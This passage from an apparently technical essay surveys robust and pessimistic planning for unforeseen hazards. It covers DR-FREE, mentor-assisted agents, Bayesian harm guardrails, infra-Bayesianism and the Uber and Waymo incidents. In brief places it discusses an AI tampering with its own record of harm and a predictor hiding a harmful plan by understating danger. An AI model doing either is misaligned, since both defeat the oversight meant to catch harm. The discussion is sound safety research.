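In the rover tests, the cost function listed every obstacle in its correct place, and only the model of how the rover moves was wrong. If the cost function had lacked one of its six bumps, nothing in DR-FREE would have steered the rover away from that obstacle at any radius. The worst environment in the set can push the rover into places that the cost function penalizes, but it cannot add a penalty that the designer left out. The delivery robot's forklifts are a hazard missing from the cost function, so the experiments do not test that case.

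An engineer can look for such a gap by estimating the costs from a record of the rover's movements, because the softmax policy is simple enough to allow this. Shafiei and colleagues recovered a cost map that closely resembled the real one, and rovers steered by the recovered costs also reached their goals. An obstacle missing from the original costs would also be missing from the recovered map, but an engineer would have to know where to look for it.

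The trained model also limits the support of the uncertainty set, as in any KL set. DR-FREE further excludes any environment that allows a state with zero probability under the target model, because the free energy would then be infinite. Since the target model expresses goals, a designer who considered injuries unacceptable and gave them a target probability of exactly zero would exclude from the set every environment in which injuries can happen. The rover tests avoided this problem because a bell curve gives some probability to every point in the arena.

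The researchers also set the agent's radius themselves rather than having the agent learn it from its own prediction errors. Shafiei and colleagues leave learning the radius and handling errors in the cost function to future work. The agent did not revise its model while driving, so the tests do not show how DR-FREE would combine with the growth and fault detection that other active inference researchers have studied.

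### Learning the model and the reward

Two follow-ups appeared in 2026, both co-authored by Giovanni Russo, one of DR-FREE's originators. No independent group seems to have replicated or criticised the method in print so far.

In March, Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Robust Control*, combined DR-FREE with MaxDiff, so that the agent learns both its dynamics and its reward from experience. They obtain the target model by widening the trained model's own prediction, which encourages exploration. For a bell curve in $n$ dimensions, this multiplies the variance by a factor $\lambda$ that solves

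$$\frac{n}{2}\left(\lambda - 1 - \ln\lambda\right) = \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the divergence the designer permits. In two dimensions, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.31 nats doubles the variance.

They also extend the guarantee to errors in the reward by treating the running total of costs as part of the state. If the cost at each step can be wrong by up to $\Delta$, and the model assumes noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in the recorded cost, then adding $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ to the radius covers the error. When $\Delta = \sigma$, this adds half a nat. A small $\Delta$ would cover a bump that is slightly too low, but a missing bump would need a $\Delta$ as large as the whole penalty, and nobody would know to allow for an error there.

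The radius is meant to link robustness to the learned model's uncertainty, but the formula is again the divergence of a goal distribution from the model's prediction. Far from the goal, the radius shrinks when it should grow, so the agent plans against a smaller set as the prediction becomes more uncertain. For example, if a one-dimensional goal has a spread of 0.1 metres and the prediction is centred one metre away, the radius is 50 nats when the prediction's spread is also 0.1 metres, but only about 13 nats when it is 0.2 metres.

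On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the trained agent reached its goal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 6 of 20 for MaxDiff. The researchers also trained a policy for a Franka robot arm in simulation and moved it to a real arm without further tuning. The arm placed a cube directly when the table was clear and lifted it over an obstacle when one was in the way. They present these as two representative runs and report no comparison method on the real arm.

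Another test used a pick-and-place task with obstacles and scaled the radius by different factors, with five trials at each setting. A trial succeeded if the arm reached the goal and stayed at least seven centimetres from the centre of every obstacle.

| Factor | Average cost (best = 1) | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 80% |
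| 100 | 9.50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 56.8 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 148 | 0% |

The rover's collision was therefore not specific to one arena. Jesawada and colleagues describe factors above 1 as more conservative, but report that the arm gave more priority to reaching its goal and hit obstacles more often. A factor of zero removes the uncertainty set and reduces the method to MaxDiff. MaxDiff also avoided the obstacles in all five trials, but at nearly twice the cost. In this task, the uncertainty set made the arm more efficient, but any safety benefit was too small to detect in five trials.

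### Doubt about the target

In April, Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, moved the doubt from the environment to $q$. The agent now knows how the world responds to its actions but has only a nominal target model, $\bar q$. For each action it looks for the nearby target that makes its behaviour look worst:

$$\max_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \bar q)\,\le\,\eta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

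This problem is harder than the original one because it can have several local peaks. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, the nominal target gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the radius is 0.1. At one edge of the set, the target gives the first outcome a probability of 0.19, and the divergence is 0.24 nats. At the other edge, that probability is 0.62 and the divergence is 0.03 nats. A target between the two edges matches the action perfectly, so its divergence is zero. A search that starts between that target and the second edge climbs to 0.03 and stops, underestimating the worst case by a factor of eight.

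The paper rewrites the objective as a difference of two convex functions and adapts the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the objective with a straight-line approximation, finds the best point in the set under that approximation, and moves part of the way there. Each accepted step improves the result. The paper claims as a theorem that the algorithm converges to a solution, but its proof sketch shows only that the algorithm reaches a point where no small change helps, such as the 0.03 peak in the example above.

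The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright. The nominal target was the upright position, and they set the radius by hand:

$$\eta = 0.3 + 0.02\,\omega^2 + 0.01\,u^2$$

Here $\omega$ is the pendulum's speed and $u$ is the motor's torque, so uncertainty grows with both. Over 100 simulations, the policy brought the pendulum upright and kept it there. The task was fairly easy, since the motor could supply a torque of 3 newton-metres and gravity's torque never exceeds 2.45. The paper gives no results for a radius of zero, so it is unclear whether the uncertainty set was necessary.

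## The case for pessimism over many models and asking for help

The KL set in DR-FREE can only reweight outcomes that a single nominal model already allows. An agent with many models can also plan for the ones it finds less likely, some of which may include the forklifts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent of this kind. It plans for the worst of its believable models and can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe.

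The combination of pessimism over many models and asking for help is meant for failures that nobody has listed. If designers could define every bad outcome, they could simply program the agent to avoid them all.

### Planning for the worst believable model

The agent starts with a countable class of world-models, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history so far, so the environment need not have a fixed list of states or allow recovery from mistakes. At each step the agent takes models in order of weight, starting with the most probable, until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. With $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ for this set, it follows the plan

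$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \,\in\, \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that plan $\pi$ would earn in model $\nu$ from now on, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the delivery robot has three models, which differ only in how often the short route injures someone. A punctual trip earns 1, a late one earns 0.6, and an injury ends the robot's earnings for good. Each trip counts 1 percent less than the one before. The models start with weights of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the robot then makes its twenty trips without injuring anyone.

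| Injury rate on the short route | Weight after 20 safe trips | Value of the short route | Value of the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.92 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models, values the short route at 0.95 and takes it. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the set contains only the first model, so the pessimistic robot also takes the short route. With $\beta$ at 0.99, the set also includes the second model. The short route's worst-case value falls to 0.16, so the robot takes the long route.

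The robot can lose this caution. If the mentor drives the short route another 25 times without an injury, the first model alone holds more than 99 percent of the belief, and the robot goes back to the short route. At a true injury rate of 5 percent, a run of 45 safe trips has a probability of 10 percent. In Bayesian updating, the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a fraction $\delta$ of its starting value is at most $\delta$. Here the weight would have to fall from 9 percent to 1 percent, which has a probability of at most 11 percent.

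### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, at any point in its life. Here $\mu$ is the true environment and $w(\mu)$ is its prior weight.

The constant $c_E$ comes from the proof, which uses an alternative model that makes the same predictions as the true environment until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before $E$ change the weights of the alternative model and the true environment by the same factor, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed at $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the alternative model stays in the set, and any plan that would now cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, asks the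 mentor.

Nobody has to describe $E$ or even know that it is bad. The class contains all models up to some limit on computing time and memory, so it includes a twin for every event that is easy enough to recognise within that limit. However, the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If the true environment has a prior weight of 9 percent and the twin has a thousandth of that, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a $\beta$ of about 0.9999991.

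The theorem covers only events without precedent. Cohen and Hutter define an event by the history up to and including the agent's latest action. If a robot has only ever used the long route, entering the loading bay is unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably not be the first to cause that event. After twenty trips through the bay, there is a precedent, so the theorem does not rule out a twenty-first trip, even though it carries the same 5 percent risk. An injury that only sometimes follows an action lowers the value of the short route, as in the table, but not to zero.

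### What the mentor adds

A pessimistic agent avoids experiments that would teach it more, so on its own it could follow a poor plan forever. The mentor's choices provide the missing experience. Before each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the delivery robot is sure that the mentor would take the short route, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it asks before about 3 percent of trips.

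Unless every plan has a worst value of zero, the agent asks for help because the mentor might earn more, rather than because the situation looks dangerous. In the example, asking sends the robot into the loading bay. The method therefore needs a mentor who avoids catastrophe when acting, but who need not be able to spot one coming. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over schemes in which a person watches and intervenes, since the watcher may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster.

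Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's plan eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives one half, the agent ends up picking heads more than half the time. But these results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent needs, and they point out that bounds on regret are impossible in general environments because some mistakes cannot be undone.

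Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the world-models altogether. Their agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. In place of a prior over worlds, they assume that advice carries over between similar situations:

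$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, and $L$ is a constant. The left side is what the agent loses on input $x$ by copying the advice it got for $x'$.

Their first result is that, in general, any agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Their second result is that if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, both the rate of asking and the total extra risk fall to zero as the run gets longer. The agent's candidates must therefore include the true mentor, though they no longer need to include the true world. The inputs also have to contain whatever the mentor reacts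 to. If a worker stops at the bay because of a forklift, the robot learns little from this when its inputs are the same with and without the forklift.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this line of work to environments where actions have lasting effects. According to the paper, most earlier work with mentors guaranteed only safety, and the two papers with guarantees on reward had bounds that grow in proportion to the number of states. The 2025 paper's bound does not grow this way, but it does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions used to describe a situation.

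### A guardrail with a bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply pessimism to a separate guardrail instead of to the agent. The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

They explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote fails if the correct member is in the minority. Taking the most alarming prediction of any member always gives a safe upper limit, but it may be far too high. Their compromise consults only theories with enough support. Ranked by posterior weight $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$, theory $n$ qualifies if

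$$w_n \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the qualifying theories, for any action. The bound holds even if the data change as the agent's behaviour changes.

With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the first two of the robot's three models qualify, so the bound on the short route's risk is 5 percent. The average over all three models is 0.18 percent. A guardrail that blocks risks above 1 percent would allow the trip if it used the average but stop it if it used the bound. Since the true model's prior weight is 9 percent, this $\alpha$ gives the bound a guaranteed reliability of just under 89 percent. Guaranteeing 99 percent reliability would require an $\alpha$ below 0.0009.

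The approach can also help prevent tampering with the record of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. While the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can separate them, and both are likely to qualify if $\alpha$ is small enough. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

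Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The guardrail starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends, so the most profitable options are also the most dangerous. This represents a conflict between a user's profits and safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each at every setting.

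With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. For large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of options with a true harm probability of 0.5. Even a guardrail that knew the hidden list allowed many deaths when it accepted risks of up to 10 percent per step, since an agent that takes a 10 percent risk 25 times has a 93 percent chance of dying.

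The theorem applies to only a small part of this range. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a bound with 90 percent reliability requires an $\alpha$ below 0.0001, which is near the end where the guardrail blocked almost everything. Bengio and colleagues call excessive caution an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

Two later papers build a larger proposal around such a guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts consequences without pursuing goals and can vet the actions of other AI systems. The paper acknowledges that the system's estimates are undefined for queries that depend on a scenario with effectively zero probability, and suggests rejecting those queries. This is sensible when someone asks about such a scenario, but people won't ask about something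 they haven't thought of, such as forklifts.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, 2026) argue that training is unlikely to give a disinterested AI predictor hidden goals. The predictor learns to match a Bayesian posterior, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A predictor with a harmful plan would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training favours the rare predictors that do. However, the guarantee is relative to the posterior. They write that whether the posterior itself captures the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

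### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

All these Bayesian guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the candidates. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, weakens this assumption. In the version that Appel and Kosoy (2025) use in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The environment may pick any distribution from the set, and may pick differently each time in response to what the agent has done. A hypothesis is true if the environment always stays inside its sets, so several can be true at once. The agent values an action by its worst case:

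$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \,\in\, M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,[r]$$

Here $r$ is the reward. This resembles planning with an uncertainty set around one nominal model, except that the agent has many sets, which need not be centred on any model, and must learn which sets are true.

Their example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, who may also change their behaviour in response to the robot. A hypothesis can give exact probabilities for the objects while placing almost no constraints on how the people behave.

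The delivery robot could hold a hypothesis about only the long route, that at most one trip in a hundred ends in injury. If a safe trip earns 1 and an injury earns 0, the worst-case expected reward is 0.99 for the long route and 0 for the short one, so the robot takes the long route. The hypothesis is true whether the bay contains forklifts, loose shelves or nothing dangerous.

If an agent learns by conditioning every distribution in its set on what it has seen, the plan with the best worst case can differ from the one it chose at the start. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by taking, for each distribution, the value of what can still happen and adding the value the agent would have received in the outcomes that did not occur.

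Appel and Kosoy measure success by regret against the best worst-case value that any true hypothesis promises:

$$\text{Regret} = T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the new algorithm's regret provably grows no faster than $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. To cut the average regret per episode tenfold, an agent needs about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times under the old one. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already proved a square-root bound for simpler, one-step decisions. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound.

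*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a first working infra-Bayesian agent on a choice between two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm sometimes gives a reward of −1,000 instead. The Bayesian agents start with a specific probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one and plans for the worse case.

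| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The agent is much safer than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior, and it gives up a lot of reward in safe worlds. Every agent in the test had the trap among its hypotheses, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent gives a known danger the wrong probability. Aryal and colleagues, however, present the theory as a way to handle worlds outside the hypothesis class. The implementation also handles only one-step decisions and small sets of hypotheses.

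### A hazard that no candidate describes

If none of the robot's candidate theories includes injuries on the short route, the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues fails completely. It takes the highest harm probability among the qualifying theories, which is zero here because all of them assign zero probability to harm on that route.

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps some protection, though their theorem no longer applies. Its class contains a pessimistic twin of every model, including the wrong ones. If one wrong model dominates the agent's belief, its twin predicts the past equally well and keeps a fixed share of the weight. With $\beta$ high enough, the agent still avoids entering the loading bay for the first time, because the twin predicts zero reward afterwards, whatever the bay contains. The same caution can help with the gas leak in the boiler room, which most of the earlier methods could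 not handle. An agent that has never opened a certain valve can treat opening it as unprecedented, even if it has no category for gas. But if the valve leaks during a routine the agent has followed a hundred times, this protection doesn't apply because the routine is already familiar.

An infra-Bayesian robot is safe if it relies on the hypothesis that leaves open what happens on the short route. It will probably also have more specific hypotheses, such as one in which the short route injures someone at most once in a thousand trips. That hypothesis is false, but it predicts more reward and is consistent with twenty safe trips. A learner with low regret has to act on it until the data refute it, which here means until people are injured. As in Kandemir and Çelikok's theorems, an injury adds only a small loss to regret. Protecting against irreversible harm requires something more, such as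 a mentor. Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent with a mentor in 2019, but that result assumed a finite set of models that includes the true one.

### Whether a large enough class settles the matter

The usual defence of realizability is to make the class of models so large that it contains the true one if the world follows computable laws. Cohen and Hutter suggest using all the probabilistic world-models that a computer program can approximate from below, and consider the assumption "innocuous" for a class of that size. Bengio and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for models written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, since every known scientific theory can take that form.

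One difficulty is computation. Cohen and Hutter concede that they cannot ensure a tractable posterior for such a class, and that their agent is practical only for very simple ones. Appel and Kosoy argue that more computing power will not remove this difficulty, because the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it. A class that includes an exact description of the world will therefore always be too large for the agent to use. An agent that approximates it with a smaller class loses the larger class's guarantee.

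The true environment's low prior weight is a separate problem, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. A prior over programs has to give long programs very little weight, typically halving it for each extra bit. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, its weight is about $10^{-301}$, and both safety theorems need $1-\beta$ and $\alpha$ to be smaller still. At that level almost any model counts as believable, so the agent would ask its mentor about everything or the guardrail would block everything.

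Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can act first. After enough steps under the mentor's control, the data will have eliminated most false models, and the true one can have a large weight when the agent starts acting on its own. This works for whatever the mentor's experience reveals. If rival models lose 0.1 nats per step relative to the true one, about 7,000 steps make up for a 1,000-bit disadvantage.

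It does not work for a hazard that the mentor avoids. Suppose describing the forklifts takes 50 extra bits, and the mentor never goes near the loading bay. The models with and without forklifts then predict the same data, so their weights stay in the ratio set by the prior. The true model has about $10^{-15}$ of the weight of its simpler rival, however long the mentor drives. The twin in which entering the bay is forbidden may need far fewer bits, since "the loading bay" is easier to describe than what happens inside it. For hazards like this one, the agent's safety depends more on having a short description of where it has never been than on having the true model in its class.

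## Whether the warning comes before the harm, and what caution costs

Expanding a model and testing it depend on observations, so they protect people only if a hazard leaves some trace before it hurts anyone. Planning for the worst case and asking for help can work without such a trace, but they also stop the agent from taking actions that would have been safe. In practice, the choice between the positions depends on how often a warning comes before the harm and how much is lost when caution prevents safe actions.

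### How long a hazard can stay hidden

The delivery robot injures someone on 5 percent of its trips along the short route. The chance of $n$ trips without an injury is $0.95^n$, so there is a 51 percent chance that the first 13 trips give no sign of danger.

A run of harmless trips still puts a limit on the danger. If the true rate is $p$, the run has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives

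$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, the rate is no higher than about $3/n$, because a higher rate would probably have caused an injury by now. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for $n$ above 30. For worst-case planning, the robot used radii from its past trips, 3.0 percent for the long route and 13.9 percent for the short one. These are exact versions of the bound, which the rule approximates as 3 and 15 percent.

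Small risks take a long time to rule out. To show that a route injures people on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the robot needs about 3,000 trips without an injury. Even if the true rate were one in 2,000, the robot would have a 78 percent chance of injuring someone during those trips.

The rule also covers only one kind of event, which someone has to name in advance. In *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, Painsky (2022) derives a bound that covers every unseen kind at once, however many there are, so nobody has to list them. For 20 trips, the bound is about 20 percent, which means the robot can be fairly confident that no single kind of mishap it has yet to encounter happens on more than one trip in five. That is far too loose to show whether the loading bay is safe.

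*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds as estimates can also backfire. Suppose the robot has driven a perfectly safe detour five times. The 95 percent bound on the detour's injury rate is 45 percent, so if the robot compares bounds, it will prefer the short route, which has forklifts but a bound of only 13.9 percent. The paper recommends putting everything already known into the prior and using the whole range of uncertainty.

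### Estimating the chance of something new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the total probability of everything not yet seen, while they were working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The estimate is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once in $n$ observations. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably more that have not turned up at all.

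On the short route, the robot has been on time 19 times and late once. Lateness is the only outcome it has seen exactly once, so the estimated chance of something new is 1/20, or 5 percent. This matches the true rate of injury only by coincidence. After one more late trip, no outcome would have been seen exactly once, so $f_1$ and the estimate would both be zero. The estimate is already zero on the long route, where the robot has been on time 80 times and late 20 times.

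The answer also depends on how finely the robot sorts its experience. Suppose it records the cause of each delay on the long route and finds 12 queues at the lift, five locked doors, a burst sack, a lost pallet and a stray dog. Three of these causes occurred only once, so the estimate rises from zero to 3 percent.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply this reasoning to machine learning systems before deployment. They estimate how much of the probability lies in states with fewer than $\tau$ training examples. Using recordings from wearable motion sensors, they divided 14 activities into 78 states by sensor tilt and movement intensity. With a finer division, about 95 percent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. However, they calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give a state with no examples a probability of zero, so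 the 95 percent includes only states seen one to four times.

Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each state by how bad its consequences would be. This works for rare states that a designer can name, but nobody can choose the weight for an unknown unknown, because Good–Turing estimates only the chance of something new, not whether it will be a stray dog or an injury. More data does not always make the estimate accurate either. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that for some distributions the ratio of the estimate to the true value does not converge to one.

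### When near misses come first

Near misses can give an earlier warning. Suppose a forklift forces the robot to brake on 20 percent of trips and injures someone on 5 percent. Of the trips on which a forklift matters, four in five are near misses, so there is an 80 percent chance that the first such trip harms nobody. In general, if near misses have rate $m$ and injuries have rate $h$, the chance that at least $k$ near misses come before the first injury is

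$$\left(\frac{m}{m+h}\right)^k$$

| Near misses per injury | One near miss before the first injury | Five near misses before the first injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% |
| 20 | 95% | 78% |

The last column matters because an alarm with a threshold high enough to avoid false positives may go off only after several odd trips. If there are four near misses per injury, a robot that reacts to the first near miss will usually avoid hurting anyone, but one that reacts only after five usually won't.

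If 100 robots in similar warehouses pool their records, the first injury still comes after about 20 trips on average, counted across the fleet, but the other 99 robots can then avoid the short route. If each robot had to learn from its own accidents, about 100 people would get hurt.

The harm itself is the first evidence when the hazard has no harmless version, or when the sensors cannot detect one. It can also be the first evidence when the sensors detect a warning but the software discards it.

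### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's software predicted where an object would go from its type, its past positions and a typical goal for that type. It could label an object a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still predict that they would cross from their movement, as long as it kept labelling them pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's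 past positions and treated it as new.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
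| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The Uber car's sensors detected the woman in good time, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. When the software finally predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for one second, as designed, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

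The NTSB named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber already had evidence that pedestrians would jaywalk, though jaywalking was missing from the software's list of goals. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The operators' training also included motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

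The record of injuries would have been falsely reassuring. Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, and none involved a car hitting a pedestrian. For 50,000 trips, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 17,000 trips. But that calculation assumes constant conditions. Uber kept changing the software, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The earlier trips also had human supervision, so they are weak evidence about the software alone.

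### Which remedy would have helped

The best-supported answer is a second, simpler system. The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber had switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brake avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. In a closed-course test with a dummy, the British organisation Thatcham Research found that the same model of car either stopped in time or slowed substantially. Of the proposals in the previous sections, the separate guardrail of Bengio and colleagues is the most similar, but Volvo's brake has a much simpler task, since it only has to recognise something in the car's path.

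Adding the missing possibility to the model would probably have worked too. After the crash, Uber let its software predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere and made it keep an object's history when the object's label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than four seconds before it and avoided her. This supports the case for a larger model, but the engineers who made the additions already knew what had gone wrong. It is unclear whether an agent that grows its own model would have added jaywalking from the earlier encounters.

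The case for an alarm is more speculative. The software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay where she was, but she kept walking. Each time it relabeled her, it erased the history that would have shown the error. An alarm would have had to follow the raw positions from the laser scanner, whatever the label, and it might also have gone off for many harmless objects. Engineers could measure its lead time by replaying the crash recording and its rate of false alarms by replaying recordings of ordinary trips.

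A worst-case planner could have allowed for an object labelled "other" moving at walking pace in any direction. That would have covered the woman's movement, since she walked into the car's path within 5.6 seconds. The car might then have slowed early, but it might also have slowed for every bin and bush with the same label. Nobody has measured that trade-off for this car.

Uber's design included asking the operator for help, but it gave her 0.2 seconds' notice. The mentor in Cohen and Hutter's theory makes the decision when the agent asks, while Uber's operator had to watch the road for hours and notice by herself that something was wrong. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse as the automation fails less often.

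### When a whole fleet asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed, and it waited for the answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these workers advise the car but do not take control of it.

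Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had set up the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended the service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic or other drivers caused some of the stops.

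The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency calls overall rose by only about 40 percent. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, mostly on hold. The agency says its records were not designed to count such incidents and probably miss many of them.

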